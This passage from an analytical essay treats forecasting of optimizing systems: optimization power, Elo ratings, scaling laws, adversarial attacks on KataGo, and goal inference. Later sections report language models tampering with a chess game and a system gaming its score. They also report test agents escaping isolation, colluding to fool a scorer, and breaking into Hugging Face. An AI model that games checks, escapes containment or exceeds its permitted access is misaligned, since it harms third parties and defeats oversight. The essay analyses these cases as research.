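The two sides are equal if the same option is best in every possible case, as when a chess player has only one sensible recapture. The gap is small if the options differ little in value. If weak moves in the worked example won 85 percent of the time instead of 30, the random mover would win 87 percent of the time and the sighted mover at most 90 percent. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) placed games on a scale from fair roulette, where cleverness can't influence the results, through blackjack to chess and Go. Even a very intelligent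 player's roulette results would be unpredictable.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how strongly a system steers toward its preferred outcomes, without referring to its moves. *Optimization* (2008) gives the recipe. List all possible outcomes from best to worst by the system's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total number of outcomes. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of this fraction, in bits:

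optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. With 20 bits, a system can hit a target that a random choice would hit about once in a million attempts.

If outcomes are not equally likely by default, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least this well without the system's steering. The invented airport drive had about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. Suppose 1,000 of them reach the airport in time. A driver who turned at random would succeed about once in 3.5 million drives, so a friend who gets there in time has exerted nearly 22 bits of optimization. A passenger who expects this can predict that the friend will take one of those 1,000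 sequences without knowing any of the turns.

The more intelligent Yudkowsky believes a system to be, the more probability he puts on outcomes that rank high in its preferences. He finds it useful to treat something as an optimizer when it is easier to predict from its goals than by working out its exact state and actions. A billiards table usually fails this test, because predicting where the balls will stop after a shot requires following the collisions.

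The measure credits luck. In the worked example, a win counts as 1 bit, because a random mover wins half the time, and a loss counts as 0 bits, so the random mover averages half a bit without steering anything. A reader of *Optimization* also pointed out that the measure ignores the resources a search uses, so an exhaustive search would usually score best. When the aim is to measure intelligence, Yudkowsky's post meets this objection by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

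Another reader objected to using the measure as evidence that something is optimizing. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce one that good only once in 1,024 attempts. An observer has to compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one. The objection seems right, and it applies to forecasting too, because a result that would be impressive for a beginner can show that a supposed grandmaster is an impostor.

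The hardest problem is choosing the default probabilities. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the surroundings, and working it out may be as difficult as the original problem. The default must also leave out the system being measured. The passenger already takes his friend's skill into account when he estimates a 97 percent chance of arriving on time. If that estimate were the default, the friend's successful drive would count as only 0.04 bits.

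### When the observer becomes the smarter party

The passenger's problem with the default suggests that calling something an "optimizer" may partly describe what the observer knows. Vingean agency, as Demski defines it, does depend on the observer. Bob sees Alice as having it only while he thinks she knows more than he does, and no longer does once he can predict her directly.

The same thing happens in the worked example if the observer learns to see which moves are strong. With 20 moves, her uncertainty about the sighted mover's choice falls from 4.3 bits to about 2.7. She is still unsure which of roughly seven equally strong moves the mover will choose, but that choice doesn't affect the result. A player who picked moves at random according to her new forecast would win exactly as often as the sighted mover. She could now work out the chance of a win from her move forecasts alone, without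 relying on the belief that the mover is good at the game.

As long as Bob thinks Alice knows more than he does, he learns about the world by watching her. In Demski's example, Bob knows Alice wants cheese, sees her turn left, and concludes that there is probably cheese to the left. He has little need to track her beliefs separately, because he would adopt any he learned about. Now suppose Bob has just seen somebody move the cheese to the right while Alice was out of the room. He then learns from her left turn only where she thinks the cheese is. Most real cases lie in between, with each of them knowing things the other doesn't.

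Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the observer traces the machine's workings. From the design stance, she follows its program and assumes that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with goals and information, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, divided the intentional stance into steps. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and finally what it ought to do.

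The intentional stance uses goals to predict *actions*, and it works well when the observer can solve the agent's problem herself. In Dennett's example, a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict which way it will go. To predict a strong chess computer's move, the observer has to find the best move herself, which she may not be able to do. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". They may fail if several moves seem equally good, if the program has a flaw, or if the observer is "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move. He still thought this method was a person's best hope of beating the strongest machines of the day.

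The club player who expects to lose to Deep Blue also starts from its goals, but she predicts the result by assuming that Deep Blue will find a good move, without finding the best move herself. Her forecast of the result can therefore stay reliable after her forecasts of its moves have become poor.

On the scale in *Relative Abstracted Agency*, the club player's method is at the end that relies on goals alone. Dennett's method is next to it and suits a competent player, a little weaker than the engine, who asks what she would do with its goals and resources. The essay also proposes placing a target on the scale by asking whether the modeler would gain more from one bit about the target's goals or one bit about its physical state. The bit about physical state is worth more for a rock, and the bit about goals is worth more for a far superior intelligence. The comparison is hard to make precise,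 and when one of the essay's readers asked how to separate the two kinds of question, they got no formal answer.

Dennett thought that goals remain relevant no matter how clever the observer is. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page, includes his example of Martians who can predict human behavior by physics alone. They predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes on the telephone to order 500 shares of General Motors. In Dennett's view, they would still miss an objective pattern unless they also saw him as someone with beliefs and desires. Many other finger movements would have placed the same order.

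The disagreement with Demski is smaller than it looks, because Vingean agency concerns what an observer needs to make a forecast. The Martians can forecast what the stockbroker will do without considering his goals, but they would need to consider those goals, or something equivalent, to describe what all his possible orders have in common.

### Whether "it is intelligent, so it will win" explains anything

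In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a blogger known as XiXiDu argued that such statements are empty. He suggested deleting "intelligence" from a sentence to see whether anything changes. "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "The AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", which predicts the same thing. He also suggested replacing "intelligence" with "magic", and argued that the sentence would tell us just as much about how the system will behave. He thought the word satisfies people's curiosity without giving them a usable model.

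A reader replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Someone who says a cheetah will win a race because it is fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or competitors who weren't trying, without describing the cheetah's muscles. Similarly, "the general won because he was intelligent" rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. If these explanations are right, the cheetah should also win again without a head start, and the general should do well with a smaller army than he had last time.

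Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov and Mr. G in *Belief in Intelligence* shows that a belief about skill also rules out many results. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds a general test, which is whether stating a system's goal and power shortens the total description of events. In the worked example with 20 moves, someone who thinks the mover is random needs 1 bit per game to record the results. If he knows that the mover can see strong moves and wants to win, he needs about 0.47 bits on average. If stating that belief takes 20 bits, the total description becomes shorter after 38 games. The record of moves still takes 4.3 bits per game, so all the information in the belief is about the results.

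The objection does hold when "brilliant" is used circularly. If the only evidence that a general is brilliant is the victory his brilliance is supposed to explain, calling him brilliant adds nothing, so the evidence of his ability has to come from somewhere else. Another reader noted that one in 16 equally able generals would win four even battles in a row by luck alone.

XiXiDu's nanotechnology example also raises a problem that the cheetah comparison does not address. The sighted mover wins because strong moves are usually available, and if he had only one move to choose from, he would do no better than the random mover. Intelligence helps a system find the best of its options, so anyone who predicts that an intelligent system will achieve a particular feat needs a reason to think that one of those options would achieve it. In chess, that reason comes from centuries of play, which have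 shown that a stronger player can usually find a way to beat a weaker one. For a technology that nobody has built, it has to come from physics and engineering.

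## Judging how competent a system is, and how ratings fail

Anyone who forecasts that a system will win needs evidence before the game starts that it is good at winning. In chess the usual evidence is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score when they play each other.

### What a lead of 400 points means

A player scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. If she leads her opponent by *D* rating points, then

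expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

The formula comes from a simpler model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a strength, and a player's expected score is her share of the two players' combined strength. A player ten times as strong as her opponent should score 10/11, or 0.91. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses the fact that a rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, with 400 points for each factor of ten. A lead of 800 points means a hundred times the strength and an expected score of 100/101, or 0.99. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and equal ratings give 0.50.

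Suppose an engine is rated 400 points above a club player and they play 100 games. The engine should score about 91. If the games are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 0.91 × 0.09), or 2.9, and less if some games are drawn. The total should fall between 85 and 97 about 19 times in 20. At 40 moves a game, the engine will make about 4,000 moves, and an observer can predict the total without predicting any of them.

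Over a long series, an error in the rating matters more than luck. If the engine's true lead is 350 rating points, it should score 0.88 per game. Over 100 games, the shortfall from the predicted score would be too small to distinguish from chance. Over 1,000 games, it would be about 27 game points, three times the standard deviation.

Ratings are hard to estimate from matches between players of very different strength. Neumann and Gros rated programs that play Connect Four, partly by matching them against a perfect player. Their weakest program was rated almost 1,200 points below the perfect player, so it should have won about one game in a thousand. Several programs never won, and the fitting procedure gave them a rating of minus infinity. Neumann and Gros solved this by making a series of deliberately imperfect copies of the perfect player, so that every program had opponents near its own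 level.

Ratings for very unequal players nearly always rest on a chain like this. Few club players have met Deep Blue, but they have lost to masters who lost to grandmasters who lost to engines. The formula joins the links by multiplying odds. If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, then A should have odds of 100 to 1 against C, even if the two have never met. This makes ratings very useful, and it is also the assumption most likely to fail. (The formula takes for granted, too, that both players want to win.)

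### Forecasting strength from computing power

A rating normally needs past games. For some programs, though, researchers can forecast the rating before the program has played anyone.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero's method to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the programs at intervals during training and had them play each other about 700 million times. The rating of the best program at each amount of training computation rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, until the programs reached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of the games.

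Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with computation as strength. An observer can work out these odds without being able to predict the winning number. Jones speculates that each Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that whichever program picks the better strategy wins. Jones admits that the match could also be a coincidence.

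The toy game does not match Jones's data exactly. Neumann and Gros calculated that strength in the data grows as computation to the power of about 1.3, while the toy game gives a power of 1. They then ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. In both games strength grew as computation to the power of 0.55, or about 220 rating points for each tenfold increase in computation. The table shows the expected score for each result.

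| Advantage in training computation | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 times | 0.997 | 0.93 |

So the rule depends on the game. Someone who applied the rule from Hex to Connect Four would expect a program with ten times its opponent's computation to lose one game in 20, but it would lose more than one in five. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though they note that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

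In Jones's most impressive test, a curve fitted only to small Hex boards accurately predicted how programs would do on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as the fit included more small boards. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so these forecasts were about harder versions of the game than any in the fit. That is closer to what a forecaster usually wants, although the test was still limited to Hex.

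Neumann and Gros (2024) later reported a less encouraging result in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They trained networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces. Ratings rose steadily with size up to a point, then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the larger networks had not simply reached perfect play.

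Neumann and Gros think the cause lies in the rules. In both games players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, and these turn up constantly in training. In Oware the large networks got better at judging such endings and worse at judging openings, where judgement matters more. A plain search could have found the right move in most of the endings anyway. The explanation is plausible but unfinished, since removing the late positions from training did not cure the problem. For a forecaster the trouble is that the reversal came abruptly. Someone who had fitted the curve to the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect it. (Forecasts of AI progress in general have the further problem that no single game defines success.)

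### Strength that goes in circles

If three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three get the same Elo rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even match for every pair, although every result is certain. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) says that Elo has "no predictive power" in such games.

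Less extreme cases cause the same problem. Suppose A scores 0.91 against B, B scores 0.91 against C, and C scores 0.91 against A. Each result alone implies a lead of 400 points, so the leads around the circle add up to 1,200. But the differences between three ratings must add up to zero around the circle, so no set of ratings can fit these results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities only if every such circuit adds up to zero. It also proposes giving each player a rating and a short list of further numbers, which together record what kind of opponent the player does well against.

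Ratings can also fail without any circle. If A scores 0.76 against B and B scores 0.76 against C, the formula predicts that A will score 0.91 against C. If A actually scores 0.80, the order from best to worst is still clear, but no three ratings match all three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games behave this way, and its subtitle describes them as "transitive, not additive". It also lists games in which players have observed circles, including the strategy games *StarCraft II* and *Age of Empires II*.

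How much this matters seems to depend on the level of play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues compare a game to a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of circles among strategies of that strength. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape and recover it from data on nine of them. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 records of human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where circles were most common in the middle of the rating range.

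The best-known failure of a rating happened at the very top, even though forecasters can be somewhat less careful there if the picture is right, and should be most careful about small rating leads between middling players.

### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing itself, was the strongest one available to the public in 2022. An earlier version had beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By any ordinary standard of evidence, "KataGo will beat this person" was a very safe forecast.

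Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The training took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

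The attacker that beats KataGo is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A human would have seen the danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker scored 97.3 percent against KataGo, which is what the Elo formula would give a player with a lead of about 620 points. A chain of ratings would have predicted that the attacker would lose practically every game, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

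People can use the attacker's strategy too. A member of the research team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

Wang and colleagues take their result as evidence against the view that play becomes more transitive as skill increases. I think the two findings may be compatible. The spinning top model describes cycles among strategies of about the same strength, and there may well be few of those among the best Go programs. The cycle involving KataGo includes much weaker players, since KataGo lost to a program that an amateur can beat. A forecaster who expected KataGo to win because there are few cycles among the strongest programs would still have been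 wrong.

KataGo's developer tried to train the weakness away by adding positions of this kind to the program's practice games, starting in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of 400 games against a repaired network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three further defenses: KataGo's own later repairs, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, and a new program built on a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers won 56, 42 and 78 percent of their games against these defenses, respectively, even though the defenders searched heavily.

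The repairs did make defenders very good at beating attacks they had already met, and new attacks generally took more computation to find. More search also helped. In *Beyond the Board*, the team's plainer summary, one attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But even the repaired programs lost to variations on the ring that make little difference to a human player.

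KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against the opponents it had met. People had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Their attacker, however, had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on and a great deal of time. So a forecaster needs to know how the next opponent is chosen. The record is excellent evidence if that opponent comes from the same group as before, but much weaker evidence, however long the record, if the opponent has been searching for a weakness. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable in this way.

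### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players have long given weaker opponents "odds" by removing one of their own pieces before the first move, and Leela's developers have trained versions of it for this kind of play. These games test how far skill can make up for a bad position.

Leela can beat strong players even when it starts without a knight. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, collected a month of results for the knight-odds version in games against people. From the fastest games to the slowest, it scored 472.5 out of 511 in bullet, 505 out of 551 in blitz and 57 out of 61 in rapid, or 92 percent overall. Its opponents had an average rating of 2389, and Sadler gives Leela's performance as 2818, a lead of 429 points. The rating formula gives an expected score of 0.92 for a lead of that size.

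The Leela Chess Zero project's own report, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), states that its odds bots had played over a million games by December 2025 and were beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games that the bots started without a rook. In blitz, a person needed to be close to the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela playing without its queen.

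These figures deserve a little less weight because people choose when to play the bots and at which odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which sorts the results by the human player's rating, suggests that the numbers are biased in Leela's favour. One odd spike in that data came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

Leela does well at odds chess partly because it doesn't play the "best" moves, which are little help to a side that is losing against perfect replies. Sadler explains that creating and keeping up tension matters more in odds chess, and that Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up two more pawns, to get chances to win. To play like this, it uses a setting called contempt, which makes it allow for a weaker opponent. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who warned that he was unsure of the facts, said that before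 the odds networks had this setting, they got worse if they searched for too long, because they found the replies that refuted their best tricks, though a human opponent would probably have missed them.

The skill that wins odds games differs from the skill that a normal rating measures, so a forecaster cannot treat a missing queen as a fixed number of points off Leela's rating. The queen's value depends on the opponent and how long he has to think. The usual estimate is that chess players perform about 500 points better in classical games, which last hours, than in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's report suggests that odds increase this gap. A person with time to think makes fewer mistakes, and Leela can't win without those mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, it would almost certainly lose every game it started without a queen, however much its play improved.

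### Outcomes that nobody can steer

How much skill can matter also depends on the game. This can be measured by the rating gap between a player who moves at random and a perfect one. The gap is zero in roulette. In Hex, Jones found that it grows by hundreds of points with each step up in board size, so skill can matter more on larger boards.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through the physics of pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, any uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a bumper. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces, however clever they are.

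The same multiplication limits anyone who wants to steer the ball by launching it carefully. If a person can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the size of a bumper by the fourth bounce. A machine that placed the ball a million times more precisely would delay this by fewer than nine bounces. If the prize depends on where the ball is after 20 bounces, the extra precision doesn't help, and a forecaster should give the machine the same chance as anybody else.

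Real pinball machines have flippers, however. Each time the ball comes down, the player can see where it is and hit it again, so earlier errors matter much less. A good player can therefore keep a ball in play far longer than a beginner, even though neither can predict where it will be 13 bounces later.

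## Knowing what a system is aiming at

Elo ratings predict results only when both players want to win. A strong player teaching her six-year-old may lose every game on purpose, and the better she is at chess, the more reliably she can do so.

The invented game with 20 moves, a third of them strong, shows how the error grows. The observer assumes that the mover wants to win, but the mover wants to lose.

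| How often the mover judges a move correctly | Observer's forecast of a win | True chance of a win | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | none |
| 80% | 70% | 37% | 33 points |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

If an observer is mistaken about the aim of a system that judges moves perfectly, she will be confident and badly wrong about the outcome, though the same mistake doesn't make her predictions worse when the system is only guessing its moves.

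*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about an AI system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions normally improve such a system, but they can make it worse if the scores are systematically wrong, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

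An observer of a chess engine usually knows what it is aiming at. Arbital notes that Deep Blue's programmers knew the criterion it used to choose moves because they had written it. The rules of chess also left it no way to win except by playing chess. Neither safeguard holds for a system that people train rather than program and that acts outside a board game. Such a system may reach the stated goal in a way nobody wanted, or it may have learned a different goal.

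### Winning without playing

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this unprompted. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

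"It will try to win" was a correct forecast for those models. "It will lose, because the engine is much stronger" was also reasonable, but it assumed, without saying so, that the models would play chess. Written scores can cause the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that rewrites itself, gamed its own score.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task, through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and return a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it intended to keep the agents isolated. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

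OpenAI had set the agents' task itself. It said afterward that they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Knowing the goal did not reveal that the agents would go through another company's servers to pursue it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, considered the choice of target one of the most surprising parts of the attack.

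Even afterward, observers disagreed about the motive. Shea-Blymyer compared the agents to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its reconstruction, The Decoder reported in July in *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revised this in August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

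ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck with these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and worked together there to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there.

METR had AI analysts sort the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of earlier test runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check the sorting in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR's reading rests on far more evidence than the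 first reading, but the exact proportions could easily be off.

The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to inspect how they had obtained the proof, so they did not submit proofs they had obtained illegitimately. OpenAI had never set up such an inspection, and METR understands that those proofs would have earned full marks. Someone who knew the agents' goal and the true scoring rule, but not their mistaken belief about it, would have forecast some quick cheating and no attack. Forecasting from a system's goals also requires knowing its beliefs, as with Alice, who turns left because she thinks the cheese is there.

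Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing because the results would help the others. By July 13, when METR's study period ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, although many had stopped running a day earlier for reasons METR could not establish. Events would therefore have given little support to a forecast that such capable agents would get their passing scores, and no one had forecast the break-in that did happen.

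Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing this as AI going rogue. He said people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. A forecaster should take that decision into account, but METR found that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

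### Learning the wrong goal

Even when designers specify exactly the goal they want, training can produce a system that pursues a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end.

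"It will get the coin" was an excellent forecast until Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The network then still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent earns little reward in a new environment because it keeps acting capably while appearing to pursue something other than the intended reward. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of a run τ, the record of what the agent saw and did. The first treats it as the work of an agent with some unknown goal *R*:

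p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R),

where η(R) is the probability of goal *R* before anyone sees the run, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce it. The other explanation averages in the same way over fixed rules of behavior that pursue nothing. If the reward is low and the goal-based explanation fits better on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

*CoinRun* (2023) later confirmed the result. A baseline agent picked up the coin 55.5 percent of the time, and a normally trained agent did so only 3.63 percentage points more often, plausibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. So the coin had little or no influence on the trained agent's behavior.

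Varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

It is a little surprising that 2 percent was enough. Suppose an agent that always runs right bumps into a randomly placed coin 55 percent of the time. If 2 percent of levels have such coins, it misses the coin in only 0.9 percent of all levels, so correcting its behavior would barely raise the average reward that training usually maximizes. Training can instead aim to minimize the agent's largest *regret* in any situation, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. In levels with randomly placed coins, that gap is 45 percent.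 *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In small simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal behavior.

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice or ways to cheat a reward, can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this "emergent misalignment" alongside goal misgeneralization as an example of models generalizing in unintended ways.

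### Working out a goal from past results

If nobody can tell the observer the goal, she can look at what the system has brought about. When a short description covers those results, such as "the car keeps ending up at the airport", Arbital suggests treating it as a possible goal and forecasting more of the same. Langosco and colleagues express the inference in one line:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R).

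The probability of a goal after a run is proportional to its earlier probability times how well it predicted the run.

In the game CoinRun, an observer can misjudge what an agent is aiming at. Suppose she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent wants the coin rather than the right-hand end of the level. While the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals predict the same behavior, so watching a million more levels leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Suppose she then moves the coin, and an agent that wants the coin gets it 95 percent of the time, while one that runs right gets it 55 percent of the time. A miss is then nine times as likely from the second agent, so one miss brings the odds down to 1 to 1, and another brings them to 1 to 9.

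An observer also has to think of the right candidate goals. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level or simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favour the second explanation. Some systems may not have a single goal. In the CoinRun agent's network, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

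Goals inferred in this way can still be used to make good forecasts. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch specific objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Some agents learned to fetch one object, and others learned to fetch two in succession. They then offered every agent pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

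Researchers treated agents' choices between pairs of objects like chess results. Each object got an Elo score for each agent, and each choice counted as a win for the object picked. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in the rest, which they did correctly in 89.7 percent of cases. The method could have failed, since nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

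Brown and Young also forecast preferences from an agent's training history, before seeing the agent choose anything. In their model, each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a ceiling. Later training starts from the values that earlier training left.

In a simplified version, the ceiling is 6 and all features gain value at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red 3 and cross 3. A red ring is then already worth 3 because it is red, so training on it next adds 1.5 to each of its features, leaving red at 4.5, ring at 1.5 and cross at 3. An agent whose latest training was to fetch rings would therefore prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, choosing the cross about 82 percent of the time when it takes either. The observer would get this wrong if she looked only at the latest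 training.

The full model used 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, a larger set that included some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents that had learned one object, it still predicted those that had learned two. They used only one kind of network, one kind of maze and a single training run for each agent, though. A variant of the model that ignored the order of training also did almost as well.

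Even the most basic pattern may not carry over to other systems. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by color, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents did the opposite. After being trained in mazes to reach a yellow line, it went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89 percent of the time.

### Means that suit many goals

An observer can sometimes forecast what a system will do without knowing its final goal. In an example on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that the builders wanted to move energy efficiently and were probably very clever, without knowing what the energy was for. Energy is useful for many purposes, as are money, information and continued existence. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will therefore seek the same means.

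According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, the claim holds only if the system chooses actions for their expected consequences and the useful strategy is among those it can search. A secure electricity supply would help a chess engine win, but an engine that searches only chess moves will never try to get one.

At a fork in a country road, the left branch leads to one village and the right branch to a motorway that serves 99 towns. An observer who thinks the next driver is equally likely to be going to any of these 100 places should be 99 percent sure that he will turn right, even though she doesn't know which one he has chosen.

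She is confident because she assumes that the destinations are equally likely. If half the drivers on that road live in the village, the right answer is 50 percent. And if the left branch served 50 towns on the coast and the right branch 50 towns inland, neither would be more useful in general. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises this kind of problem about power. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing a good deal about what it wants. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would be like a road that reached every town, which would suit every driver.

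Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the leading informal defense nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. Nearly every goal gives a system some use for more computing power, but it doesn't follow that the system will try to take control from people to get it.

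The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence for the weaker claim. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR's analysts sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and the agents were working on many different tasks. But all of them were aiming for a passing score on the same test, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the incident does not show whether systems with unrelated goals would converge on the same means.

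### What the goal leaves out

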